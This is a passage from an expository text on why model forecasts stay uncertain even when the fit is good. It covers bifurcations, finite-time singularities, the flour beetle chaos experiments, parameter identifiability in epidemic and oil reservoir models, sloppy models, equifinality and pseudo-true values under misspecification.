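Each step multiplies the state by $\varphi$, so after $t$ steps it is $\varphi^t$ times the starting value. If $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1, the state shrinks toward zero, and if $\varphi$ is above 1, it grows without limit. The bifurcation is at exactly 1, where the state stays constant.

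Suppose the estimate is 0.98 with a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.94 to 1.02. From a starting value of 100, the middle and the two ends of that interval lead to these states:

| $\varphi$ | After 1 step | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 94 | 4.5 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 98 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 1.02 | 102 | 269 | 5,250 |

After 50 steps, the starting value has been multiplied by 0.05, 0.36 or 2.7, although the one-step predictions are only a few percent apart.

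Random shocks make the difference even harder to see in data. When a shock hits the state at every step, the standard error of $\varphi$ is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)/n}$ for $n$ observations, so at $\varphi = 0.98$ a standard error of 0.02 corresponds to about 100 observations. The state's distance from zero is then typically about five times the size of a typical shock. Changing $\varphi$ from 0.98 to 1.02 therefore moves a one-step prediction by about a fifth of a typical shock, and raises the average squared error of the predictions by about 4 percent. Bringing the upper end of the interval below 1 would take nearly 400 observations, or almost four centuries of yearly data.

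Economists call $\varphi = 1$ a unit root and care about it because it determines whether shocks wear off. With $\varphi = 0.98$, the effect of each shock fades, and the standard deviation of the state levels off at about five times that of a single shock. With $\varphi = 1$, every shock is permanent, and the standard deviation reaches about seven times that of a single shock after 50 steps and keeps rising.

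### The logistic map

The yearly rule for a population with limited room, $u_{t+1} = u_t + r\,u_t(1 - u_t/K)$, also has bifurcations. With the right choice of units for the population, it becomes the logistic map,

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t\,(1 - x_t)$$

where $a = 1 + r$ and $x$ is between 0 and 1. A growth rate of $r = 0.5$ corresponds to $a = 1.5$, and the population rises smoothly to its steady state.

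That steady state is $x^* = 1 - 1/a$. The slope of the rule at $x^*$, which is $2 - a$, determines whether the population returns there after a small disturbance. Each step multiplies a small gap between $x$ and $x^*$ by this slope, just as $\varphi$ multiplied the state in the previous example. The gap closes if $a$ is between 1 and 3. Above 3, the slope is below −1, so the population overshoots its steady state by more each time. A crowded year leaves few survivors, who then have enough room to make the next year crowded again. At $a = 3.2$, the population ends up alternating between 0.51 and 0.80.

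As $a$ increases further, the cycle lengthens to four values at about 3.449 and eight at about 3.544. The doublings come closer together until about 3.570, where chaos begins. Most of the range above that value is chaotic, but it also contains windows of regular cycles, including a three-year cycle near 3.83.

An estimate of 3.5 with a standard error of 0.1 therefore leaves the type of behaviour wide open. If the error is normally distributed, the draws divide as follows:

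| Range of $a$ | Long-run behaviour | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.449 | two-year cycle | 31% |
| 3.449 to 3.544 | four-year cycle | 36% |
| 3.544 to 3.570 | cycles of eight years or more | 9% |
| above 3.570 | mostly chaos | 24% |

An error of 0.1 in $a$ changes a one-step prediction by at most 0.025.

### Growth that reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the growth rate is the same however large the quantity becomes. A small change to the equation makes the rate depend on size:

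$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

The growth rate is now $s\,y^B$. With $B = 0$, $y$ grows exponentially at the rate $s$. With $B = 0.5$, each doubling of $y$ raises the growth rate by 41 percent.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves $y$ on one side, $y^{-(1+B)}\,dy = s\,dt$, and integrate from the starting value $y_0$:

$$\frac{y_0^{-B} - y^{-B}}{B} = s\,t \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}$$

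If $B$ is positive, the expression in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at

$$t_c = \frac{1}{s\,B\,y_0^{B}}$$

At that moment $y$ is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the equation sends the state to infinity.

Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date when each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took. With $y_0 = 1$, $s = 0.03$ and $B = 0.5$, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Each takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. With $B = 0.1$, each takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and the total is 333 years. With $B = 0$, every doubling takes 23 years, so there is no singularity.

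| Year | $B = 0$ | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 100 |
| 66 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | none |

After ten years, the largest and smallest values differ by only 2.5 percent, so a short record with a little noise barely constrains $B$.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates a $B$ of about 0.55 for world output and traces the equation to von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. In 1960 they fitted it to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the equation requires a rising growth rate, and the growth rate of world population has fallen since the late 1960s, to about 1 percent a year. No real population or economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before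 $t_c$.

### Summarising an ensemble that splits

Suppose the estimate of $B$ is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, and $s$ and $y_0$ are known. About 1 percent of the draws explode by year 100, 25 percent by year 200, half by year 333 and 84 percent eventually. In the other 16 percent, $B$ is negative and growth slows for ever.

This ensemble has no finite mean, because some of the possible values are infinite. Leaving out the draws that have already exploded doesn't help, because from year 33 onwards some of the remaining draws are so close to their own singularity that the average is still infinite. A simulation with 1,000 draws may still produce a finite mean, but that mean depends mostly on whichever draw is closest to exploding, and it won't converge as the forecaster adds more draws.

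The median exists, but it doesn't show how the draws split. At year 200 it is about 9,500, although a quarter of the draws have already exploded and 16 percent are still below about 400. The median becomes infinite at year 333, when half of the draws have exploded. The upper edge of the 95 percent band becomes infinite at year 113, and the lower edge never does.

Even without a singularity, the mean and median can move in opposite directions. With $\varphi$ at 0.98 and a standard error of 0.02, the median draw shrinks to 2 percent of its starting value after 200 steps, while the mean grows to 38 times the starting value. The 16 percent of draws with $\varphi$ above 1 account for nearly all of that mean. Both summaries can also hide cycles if the draws peak in different years, just as percentile bands can miss the peak of an epidemic.

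It is more informative to sort the draws by type of behaviour, report the share of each type, and summarise each type separately. For the example with $B$, the forecast for year 200 might be that 25 percent of draws have exploded, half of those before year 155, 59 percent are still accelerating, and 16 percent are slowing down. With 1,000 draws, a share of 25 percent has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points.

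The modeller sorts draws into steady states, cycles and chaos by running each one without shocks until the effects of the starting point have faded. If the state then repeats, the number of steps between repeats is the length of the cycle. If it never repeats and the Lyapunov exponent is positive, the draw is chaotic. Some models have two possible long-run behaviours at the same parameter values, so each run should start from the system's actual state.

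Simulation software often stops with an error near a singularity, so a forecaster who discards failed runs will remove exactly the draws that explode. An explicit formula can also hide an explosion. For $B = 0.5$, the solution above gives a harmless-looking 4 at year 100 because squaring the negative number in the brackets makes it positive.

The types of behaviour should also suit the forecast horizon. Coefficients of 0.999 and 1.001 are on opposite sides of a bifurcation, but after 50 steps they multiply the starting value by 0.95 and 1.05, a difference that few users of the forecast would care about. In *Nonlinear Demographic Dynamics*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1995) similarly point out that population oscillations close to a bifurcation may die out so slowly that you can't distinguish them from permanent cycles in a record of ordinary length.

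### Flour beetles and the claim of chaos

In the 1970s, the ecologist Robert May suggested that simple rules like the logistic map might explain the erratic rises and falls of animal populations. Ecologists then searched existing population records for chaos. *Nonlinear stochastic population dynamics* (Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues, 2005) describes the results as suggestive but equivocal. Costantino and Desharnais's team of biologists, mathematicians and statisticians instead tried to produce the changes of behaviour in the laboratory, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*.

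The beetles live in half-pint milk bottles with 20 grams of flour medium, and they eat their own young. The team's model tracks larvae ($L$), pupae ($P$) and adults ($A$) in steps of two weeks:

$$L_{t+1} = b\,A_t\,e^{-c_{el}L_t - c_{ea}A_t}$$

$$P_{t+1} = (1-\mu_l)\,L_t$$

$$A_{t+1} = P_t\,e^{-c_{pa}A_t} + (1-\mu_a)\,A_t$$

Each adult would produce $b$ larvae per step without cannibalism. The exponential terms are the fractions of eggs and pupae that are not eaten, and $\mu_l$ and $\mu_a$ are the death rates of larvae and adults from other causes.

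Dennis and colleagues first fitted this model to existing data in 1995. Their estimate of $b$ was 11.7, with a 95 percent interval of 6.2 to 22.2. The best estimates implied that the population would alternate between high and low numbers in a two-step cycle, but the joint confidence region for $b$ and the adult death rate also included values that would keep it steady.

With the other parameters at their best estimates, the model predicted that as the adult death rate rose from near zero to near one, a steady population would start to cycle, become steady again, and finally go round an irregular loop without ever exactly repeating itself. Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Transitions in population dynamics* with 24 cultures of each of two genetic strains. They left some cultures alone and held the death rate in the others at one of five levels between 0.04 and 0.96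 by adding or removing adults at each count. They fitted the model to half of the cultures, and its one-step predictions closely matched the other half as well. The cultures' behaviour also changed much as predicted.

At the highest death rate, the estimates put one strain just inside the region of irregular loops and the other just outside it, where populations settle to a steady state. This difference was hard to see in the bottles, because the second strain's predicted approach to its steady state was so long and irregular that it looked much like a loop.

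For the next experiment, the team kept the adult death rate at 0.96 and varied $c_{pa}$, which controls how many pupae the adults eat. They set it to seven different values, again by adding and removing adults, and followed 24 cultures for 80 weeks, including three that they did not manipulate. The model predicted a shift from loops and cycles, through chaos, to a three-step cycle.

The team reported chaos in 1997 based on a single best estimate of the parameters. Perry, Woiwod and colleagues (1997) criticised the claim within months in *Estimating chaos in an insect population*. Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating Chaos and Complex Dynamics in an Insect Population*, then worked out how much the claim depended on errors in the parameter estimates. They used a bootstrap, generating 2,000 artificial versions of the whole experiment with noise drawn from the fitted model's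 residuals. They refitted the model to each version and classified the long-run behaviour of each refitted model without noise.

| $c_{pa}$ | Behaviour at the best estimate | Behaviour in the 2,000 refits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | loop | 73% two-step cycle, 27% loop |
| 0.05 | chaos | 39% chaos, 23% five-step cycle, 38% other cycles |
| 0.10 | 26-step cycle | 2% chaos, nearly all the rest cycles of various lengths |
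| 0.25 | eight-step cycle | 0.3% chaos, nearly all the rest eight-step cycle |
| 0.35 | chaos | 83.5% chaos, 7% 19-step cycle, 9% other long cycles |
| 0.50 | three-step cycle | 100% three-step cycle |
| 1.00 | six-step cycle | about half three-step, half six-step |

The uncertainty about behaviour remained even though the model fitted well and the parameters had narrow margins of error. One-step predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in larvae and 98.5 percent in pupae (after a square-root transformation). The interval for $b$ had shrunk to between 10.0 and 10.8.

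At the 0.05 setting, the best estimate gives chaos, so all 2,000 artificial data sets came from a chaotic model, but 61 percent of the refits produced regular cycles. If the real beetles were chaotic at this setting, repeating the experiment would therefore be more likely than not to give a fitted model with a cycle. Dennis and colleagues treat the share of refits showing each behaviour as a degree of confidence, and say they are 83.5 percent confident of chaos at 0.35. Strictly, the share measures how often repeated experiments would lead to the same conclusion if the fitted model were right, which isn't quite the probability that the conclusion is true.

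The shares also depend on an assumption about the noise. The team's 1997 fit treated random variation as affecting a whole culture at once, and it gave chaos at 0.25 and 0.35 but an eight-step cycle at 0.05. The 2001 fit attributed the variation to chance in individual births and deaths, which described the data better, and it gave chaos at 0.05 but an eight-step cycle at 0.25. Both fits gave chaos only at 0.35. Only 6 of the 2,000 refits gave chaos at 0.25, but all 2,000 used the newer noise assumption, so that share does not reflect uncertainty about the assumption itself.

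Some of the differences in the table matter less than they seem. The six-step cycle at 1.00 looks almost the same as a three-step cycle, because 1.00 is just past the point where one turns into the other. When Dennis and colleagues varied $b$ and the rate at which larvae eat eggs across their confidence intervals, the broad pattern stayed the same, with complicated behaviour below a $c_{pa}$ of about 0.5 and three-step cycles above it. The exact type of behaviour was uncertain mainly within the complicated region. Even there, a 19-step cycle takes 38 weeks to repeat, so an 80-week record contains only two full repetitions, and in noisy counts the cycle would be hard to tell from chaos.

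Strictly speaking, the beetle populations can't be chaotic. Beetles come in whole numbers, and as Henson, Costantino and colleagues point out in *Lattice Effects Observed in Chaotic Dynamics of Experimental Populations*, a model with whole-number populations of limited size and no random shocks must eventually return to a state it has already visited, so it can produce only cycles. In real populations, random shocks keep disrupting any cycle. Dennis and colleagues therefore claim only that chaotic dynamics strongly influence the populations at 0.05 and 0.35. The refits support this claim much better at 0.35 than at 0.05.

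Costantino and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested the claim at 0.35 without relying on the classification of refits. The model predicted that the sensitivity to small disturbances that comes with chaos would be especially strong when a bottle held no more than 150 larvae and no more than three adults. The team added three adults to some cultures whenever they were in this state, and to others whenever they were not. Additions made in this state greatly reduced the swings in larval numbers, while the others did not, even though the team made them more often. When the additions stopped, the large swings returned, as the model had predicted.

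## Why data that fit well can leave the forecast open

The trajectories in an ensemble can predict different futures only if more than one set of parameters fits the data. Wrong equations cause a different problem, bias, but a forecast can remain very uncertain even when the equations are exactly right and the fit is excellent.

### Two ceilings

Suppose a population follows the logistic equation exactly. It starts at 1 and grows at a rate of $r = 0.2$ a year while it is small, and its ceiling $K$ is either 1,000 or 10,000. The solution is

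$$x(t) = \frac{e^{rt}}{1 + (e^{rt} - 1)/K}$$

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 7.34 | 7.38 |
| 15 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| 30 | 288 | 388 |
| 40 | 749 | 2,297 |
| 60 | 994 | 9,421 |

The numerator is exponential growth. The ceiling appears only in the term $(e^{rt}-1)/K$, which at first is roughly the population divided by the ceiling. In year 15 that fraction is 2 percent for the lower ceiling and 0.2 percent for the higher one, so the curves differ by less than 2 percent. By year 60 the population with the higher ceiling is more than nine times as large as the other.

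Now let the true ceiling be 10,000, and let a biologist count the population once a year for 15 years with a typical error of 5 percent. The biologist tries several ceilings, finds the best growth rate for each, and notes how much the misfit $\chi^2$ (the weighted sum of squared residuals) rises above its minimum. A rise of more than 3.84 puts a value outside the 95 percent interval. With counts that happen to fall exactly on the true curve, the results are these:

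| Ceiling tried | Best growth rate | Rise in $\chi^2$ | Forecast for year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.209 | 4.4 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.203 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.2008 | 0.03 | 994 |
| 10,000 | 0.2000 | 0 | 9,421 |
| none | 0.1999 | under 0.001 | 162,000 |

The likelihood, plotted over $r$ and $K$, forms a long, almost level ridge. A tenfold cut in the ceiling $K$ barely worsens the fit if the growth rate $r$ rises by 0.0008 to compensate. The counts rule out a ceiling of 100, but not one of 300 or even unlimited growth.

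To reject the ceiling of 1,000 with data from the same 15 years, the biologist would need counts accurate to about 0.5 percent, or about 110 times as many counts with the current 5 percent error. If the biologist kept counting once a year with that same error, only ten more counts would be just enough on average, although the population would still be under 150.

### Structural and practical identifiability

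In principle the ceiling is there to be found. Perfect measurements would reveal it even in the first few years, because no two ceilings give exactly the same curve. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, write this condition as

$$m(t, \hat p) = m(t, p)\ \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat p = p$$

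where $m$ is the part of the state that someone measures and $p$ and $\hat p$ are two sets of parameters. By this definition the ceiling is structurally identifiable, but 15 noisy counts leave it practically unidentified.

Both properties depend on which data are available. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, show this with the standard model of an epidemic, which tracks the susceptible fraction $S$ and the infected fraction $I$ of a population:

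$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\rho S I}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\rho S I - I}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average infectious period and $\rho$ is the basic reproduction number, the number of people whom one case infects when nearly everyone is susceptible. New cases at first grow exponentially at the rate $(\rho - 1)/\tau$. Data from this phase determine only that combination, so a short infectious period with a low reproduction number looks the same as a long period with a high one. At the end of the wave, cases decline at the rate $(1 - \rho S_\infty)/\tau$, where $S_\infty$ is the fraction who never caught the disease. Dividing the decline rate by the growth rate removes $\tau$ and leaves

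$$\frac{1 - \rho S_\infty}{\rho - 1}$$

Since $S_\infty$ depends only on $\rho$, each value of this ratio corresponds to exactly one reproduction number, and the growth rate then gives $\tau$. A perfect record of the whole wave therefore determines both parameters.

Even a real record of a whole wave may leave the forecast open. Shayak and colleagues fitted the model to smoothed daily cases from New York City's Omicron wave, from November 2021 to February 2022, and found two nearly identical curves.

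| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious period | 2.9 days | 25.6 days |
| Basic reproduction number | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Relative error of the fit | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Fraction never infected | 41% | 0.4% |

Cases eventually fall by 13 percent a day in one version and 4 percent in the other, but the difference shows only in the tail of the wave, when there are few cases. A similar pair fits London's wave, with infectious periods of 1.9 and 29.1 days.

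The two versions give different forecasts. At the end of the wave, each case in the short-period version infects 1.5 × 0.41, or about 0.6, other people. If people then doubled their contacts, that number would rise to 1.2 and a second wave would begin. In the long-period version, it would rise only from 0.02 to 0.04, and no second wave would begin. Case data alone favour the long period only slightly, so a modeller needs outside evidence, such as from tracing individual cases, to choose between them.

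### Which forecasts are loose

A ridge makes some forecasts unreliable but has little effect on others. In the ceiling example, ceilings of 100 and 10,000 give forecasts of 22 and 24 for year 16, but their forecasts for year 60 differ by a factor of 94.

The general rule is that a forecast is loose when it depends on a combination of parameters that the data barely constrain. The matrix of second derivatives of the misfit at the best estimate makes this exact for small errors. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are directions in parameter space, each a particular combination of parameters, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how sharply the fit worsens in each direction. If $g$ is the vector of the forecast's sensitivities to the parameters, then

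$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{forecast}) \approx \sum_i \frac{(g \cdot v_i)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

with the misfit scaled so that the inverse of the matrix is the covariance matrix. A small $\lambda_i$ is a ridge. It does no harm if $g \cdot v_i$ is also close to zero, because the forecast then hardly changes along the ridge.

The population with uncertain birth and death rates from the discussion of joint draws is a simple example. Its data fixed the difference between the two rates well, and the 95 percent range after 50 years was a factor of 1.9 either way. Suppose a disease now stops all births. The forecast then depends on the death rate alone, and the range widens to a factor of 7 either way, even though the data, equations and estimates have not changed.

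### Early forecasts of COVID-19

The model that Castro and colleagues fitted to Spain contains a ridge of this kind. Its lockdown moves susceptible people into confinement at a rate $q$ per day, and they leave again at a rate $p$, so the fraction still at large falls toward $p/(p+q)$. Infections eventually decline only if

$$\beta\,\frac{p}{p+q} < r + \mu$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $r + \mu$ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The median estimates were $\beta = 0.425$, $q = 0.062$, $p = 0.007$ and $r + \mu = 0.021$. With these values infections never stop growing, and in the long run they rise by about 2 percent a day until the virus runs short of people to infect. Lowering $p$ to 0.003 brings the epidemic to a peak 87 days after confinement begins.

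Spain's data ended 18 days after confinement began. At that point the two versions differ by only 6 percent in the number infected, even before any refitting of the other parameters. In both, growth has slowed from about 40 percent a day to 12 or 13 percent. Castro and colleagues therefore stress that a bending curve does not show that a lockdown will succeed. They also point out that some popular growth curves, such as the logistic, always level off, so a forecaster who uses one has ruled out a failed lockdown before looking at any data.

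To test whether poor data caused the spread in forecasts, the team generated error-free data from the median estimates and fitted only the growth phase. The trajectories still diverged, and 3 percent of them reached a peak that the true epidemic never had. They conclude that better data would not solve the problem. The test is a little weaker than this suggests because the fitting method still allowed for noise. With a month of daily data, the prior on the noise has much the same effect as assuming an error of 2 or 3 percent. But real case counts are at least that noisy, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

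Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the predicted date for active cases to fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months.

Forecasts for Wuhan had varied widely a few weeks earlier. Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020) fitted two epidemic models to the city's confirmed cases in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?* and concluded that non-identifiability was the main reason. *From apparent to true* explains that the parameters that trade off in their work include the transmission rate and the fraction of infections that become confirmed cases.

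The fraction of infections that are confirmed acts much like the ceiling in the logistic example. In a city of 10 million, early case counts look almost the same whether that fraction is one in ten or one in a hundred. But the epidemic can produce at most a million confirmed cases if it is one in ten, and 100,000 if it is one in a hundred.

Roda and colleagues also compared their two models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. The simpler model scored much better than the one with an added stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. *From apparent to true* credits their Bayesian sampling method with overcoming non-identifiability, but this overstates what the method can do. A good sampler explores the whole ridge of parameter values that fit about equally well, so its range reflects the full uncertainty, but only new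 information can shorten the ridge.

Forecasts from curves without any epidemic mechanism are just as fragile. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* reports that early in an epidemic, a 20 percent error in the last data point could change the extrapolated infection total by several orders of magnitude, even when the fitted curve explained nearly all the variation in the data.

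A loose parameter can also leave the current state of an epidemic uncertain. Gallo and colleagues fitted a model with nine groups of people to Italy's official figures, which covered four of them: those isolating at home, those in hospital, the detected recoveries and the dead. They ran the fitting program 500 times from random starting values and kept the 40 fits with a relative error below 1.4 percent. All 40 matched the official figures closely, but their estimates varied widely for the other groups, including people with undetected infections and no symptoms.

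In a simpler model fitted to artificial data with known true values, least squares substantially overestimated the number of infections without symptoms, while Bayesian sampling substantially underestimated it. Both methods matched the measured groups well. They disagreed because they pick parameters differently along the ridge of values that fit about equally well, which is a good reason to try more than one method.

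### A calibrated oil reservoir

Reservoir engineers adjust a model's rock properties until it reproduces a field's past production, then use it to forecast future production. In *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006) challenge the common assumptions that a calibrated model will have at least some predictive power and that a model with none needs improving. Using an example from the petroleum industry, they argue that the prediction can fail even when the model contains no error.

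This can happen even in a much simpler reservoir. Suppose engineers pump water into one well to push oil toward another through two equally thick layers of rock. They hold the pressure difference constant, and water flows through the rock as easily as oil. Total production then depends only on the sum of the two layers' permeabilities (how easily fluid passes through each), so permeabilities of 100 and 100 give the same production as 150 and 50.

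The time water takes to cross each layer depends on that layer's permeability. If it takes 12 years to cross a layer with a permeability of 100, it takes 8 years to cross one with 150. So in year 10 the uniform field still produces only oil, while three quarters of the other field's output is water. Even with perfect equations and seven years of perfect production data, a modeller could not tell the two fields apart.

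Improving the equations would not help here, but measuring the flow in each layer would resolve the uncertainty. This example shows only that such failures can happen. How often they happen in real fields depends on what engineers measure and how far the forecast goes beyond past conditions.

### Ambiguity created by the computer

Sometimes the data do determine the parameters and the calculation loses the information. O'Brien, Moores and colleagues (2025), in *Here Be Dragons*, came across a case while testing a model of growth in which size $Y$ approaches a final value:

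$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \beta_0 - \beta_1 Y$$

Researchers simulated ten measurements, one time unit apart, with $\beta_0 = 10$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, and added small errors. They then estimated the parameters using fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a standard numerical method that advances the solution in short time steps. With a step of 0.5, 68 percent of 10,000 independent sampling runs came close to the true values. The other 32 percent settled on $\beta_0 = 49.3$ and $\beta_1 = 4.91$. The two sets of parameter values gave indistinguishable projections at the measurement times.

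The reason is a short polynomial. Over a step of length $h$, the exact solution multiplies the remaining distance to the final size by $e^{-h\beta_1}$. The numerical method multiplies it by

$$1 - h\beta_1 + \frac{(h\beta_1)^2}{2} - \frac{(h\beta_1)^3}{6} + \frac{(h\beta_1)^4}{24}$$

For $\beta_1 = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, both expressions give 0.607. For $\beta_1 = 4.91$, the exact factor is 0.086, but the polynomial gives 0.607 again because it falls and then rises as $\beta_1$ increases. This numerical error makes very fast growth look like slow growth.

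Smaller steps made the false answer rarer but more extreme. It appeared in 10 percent of runs with a step of 0.25 and in 2.5 percent with a step of 0.125, where the false $\beta_1$ was above 21. Moving the centre of the priors made no real difference. A run that had settled on the false values looked normal on its own. Using the exact solution removed the problem.

Both sets of parameters lead to a final size of about 10, so either would forecast that size correctly. They give different forecasts for a new individual's first time unit: the true parameters take it from 1 to 6.7, while the false ones, solved accurately, take it almost to 10. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help tell the two sets apart. Rerunning the fitted model with a much smaller step would expose the false set in seconds.

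### Loose parameters and tight predictions

A forecaster does not always need precise estimates of every parameter, as work on large models in cell biology shows. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier model of how cells respond to growth factors. Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fitting, the 95 percent interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model's predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions were nevertheless narrow enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of them.

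Gutenkunst and colleagues then examined this model and 16 others from the literature, covering systems such as daily rhythms and metabolism. In every model, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ for relative changes in the parameters were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many powers of ten. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the region of well-fitting parameters was over a thousand times longer in its loosest direction than in its tightest. They call such models "sloppy", and they call the tight directions "stiff" and the loose ones "sloppy".

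Sloppiness explains how a model can make precise predictions even when its parameters are poorly constrained. Fitting the data fixes the stiff combinations of parameters, and if a prediction depends only on those, the sloppy combinations can vary widely without affecting it.

Measuring parameters one at a time can be a poor substitute for fitting them together. In the birth-and-death example, measuring the two rates separately, each as precisely as the fit estimates it, would leave the growth rate more than four times as uncertain as the fit does. The difference can be far greater in a sloppy model with dozens of parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues found in the growth-factor model that one imprecise parameter among many precise ones often ruined a prediction. They advise modellers to choose experiments that improve the predictions they care about instead of estimating every parameter.

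They also argued that many parameters would remain uncertain even with plentiful data. They gave each model ideal data, with 100 points per parameter and errors of 10 percent. In most of the models, many parameters still had an upper limit more than twice the lower one.

Later critics disputed how general this is. In 2010 Apgar and colleagues used a computer to show that five well-chosen experiments, combining different doses with changes in gene activity, could determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within about 10 percent. Chis and colleagues added in 2016 that a sloppy model can still be identifiable. Sloppiness depends on the ratio between eigenvalues, whereas precision depends on their absolute size. If the smallest eigenvalue is 10,000, even the least constrained combination of parameters has a relative error of 1 percent, however large the other eigenvalues are.

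These objections concern the parameters more than the predictions. The growth-factor predictions were tight because they depended on parameter combinations that the original 14 experiments had already tested. A prediction for new circumstances is similarly constrained only if it depends on those combinations too. Stopping births, doubling contacts after an epidemic wave, and letting water reach the second well all make the forecast depend on a combination whose uncertainty was previously harmless. The start of saturation makes the two ceilings matter in the same way, without any intervention. The same explanation fits Van Mourik and colleagues' gene model, which gave one excellent forecast and one nearly useless one from the same posterior.

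Knowing the parameters well doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast either, if part of the state is hidden. Gallo and colleagues compared several versions of a small epidemic model in which infections without symptoms can't be counted. In one version, the data constrained the parameters poorly, yet changing the least constrained combination of parameters moved the hidden variables only about as much as the measured ones. In another, the parameters were much better constrained, but the same kind of change moved the hidden variables 15 times as much.

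They class the hidden variables in the first version as predictable, but they base this on only the loosest combination of parameters. Their calculations show that another combination in that version moves the hidden variables 34 times as much as the measured ones, the highest ratio in the comparison. This is another reason to calculate the uncertainty of each forecast separately, as van Mourik and colleagues advise, and to include all the combinations at once.

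### Equifinality

Hydrologists have argued about the same problem since the early 1990s. A model that converts rainfall into river flow may have a dozen parameters, and the British hydrologist Keith Beven found that parameter sets from across the plausible range could reproduce a river's record about equally well. Beven calls this equifinality. In a 2006 manifesto, he argued that modellers should stop searching for one best model and keep every combination of equations and parameters that fits the data acceptably.

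GLUE, a method Beven developed with Andrew Binley, puts this into practice. The modeller draws many parameter sets at random, discards those whose fit falls below a chosen threshold, and forecasts with the rest, giving more weight to those that fit better. The modeller also chooses the measure of fit, which need not be a likelihood.

Mantovan and Todini made the main reply in the same year. They objected that informal measures of fit waste information, so GLUE can treat parameter sets as nearly equal when the data clearly favour one, and its forecasts need not sharpen properly as data accumulate. Suppose that one set explains 90 percent of the variation in 1,000 daily flows and another explains 89 percent. If GLUE weights them by these percentages, they count almost equally. But the second set's squared errors are 10 percent larger, and if the daily errors are independent and normally distributed,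 the likelihood favours the first set by a factor of

$$1.1^{500} \approx 5 \times 10^{20}$$

Beven and his colleagues answered that the errors of a river model are far from independent. A model that underestimates a flood today will probably underestimate it tomorrow, so 1,000 days of data may contain far less information than the formula assumes. If they contain only as much as 20 independent measurements, the factor falls to $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, which is too small to justify discarding the second set.

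The dispute is largely about how much information a record contains. When the equations and the description of the noise are both right, Mantovan and Todini have the stronger case, because the likelihood then uses all the information in the data. Some equifinality remains even then. The ridge between the two ceilings came from a correct likelihood with independent errors, and it still ran from a few hundred to infinity. Beven's case is stronger for real rivers, where much of the error comes from the equations, and treating that error as random noise makes the parameter estimates look far more certain than they are.

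## Precise forecasts from the wrong equations

More data narrow a model's forecast around the truth if its equations are right, but usually around a false value if they are wrong.

### The least bad parameters

Suppose a population of 100 starts out growing at 10 percent a year, and its growth rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point every year, to 8 percent after 20 years and 5 percent after 50. A biologist who doesn't know about the decline fits exponential growth, which assumes a constant growth rate, to regular counts from the first 20 years. Each count has a typical error of 20 percent.

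No constant rate is correct, but the best fit is 9 percent, the true rate halfway through the record. The fitted curve stays within 3.5 percent of the true population for all 20 years, much less than the error in a single count. In year 50, the curve reaches 9,300, while the true population is 4,250.

Extra counts make this forecast more precise without making it more accurate. If the errors in the counts happen to cancel out, the 95 percent intervals are:

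| Number of counts | Growth rate | Population in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8% to 11.2% | 3,900 to 22,000 |
| 100 | 8.3% to 9.7% | 7,100 to 12,200 |
| 1,000 | 8.8% to 9.2% | 8,500 to 10,200 |
| 10,000 | 8.93% to 9.07% | 9,100 to 9,600 |

Only the forecast from ten counts includes the true population.

Statisticians call the 9 percent a pseudo-true value. The econometrician Halbert White set out the theory in 1982, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate from a wrong model settles, as data accumulate, on

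$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid \theta)\right]$$

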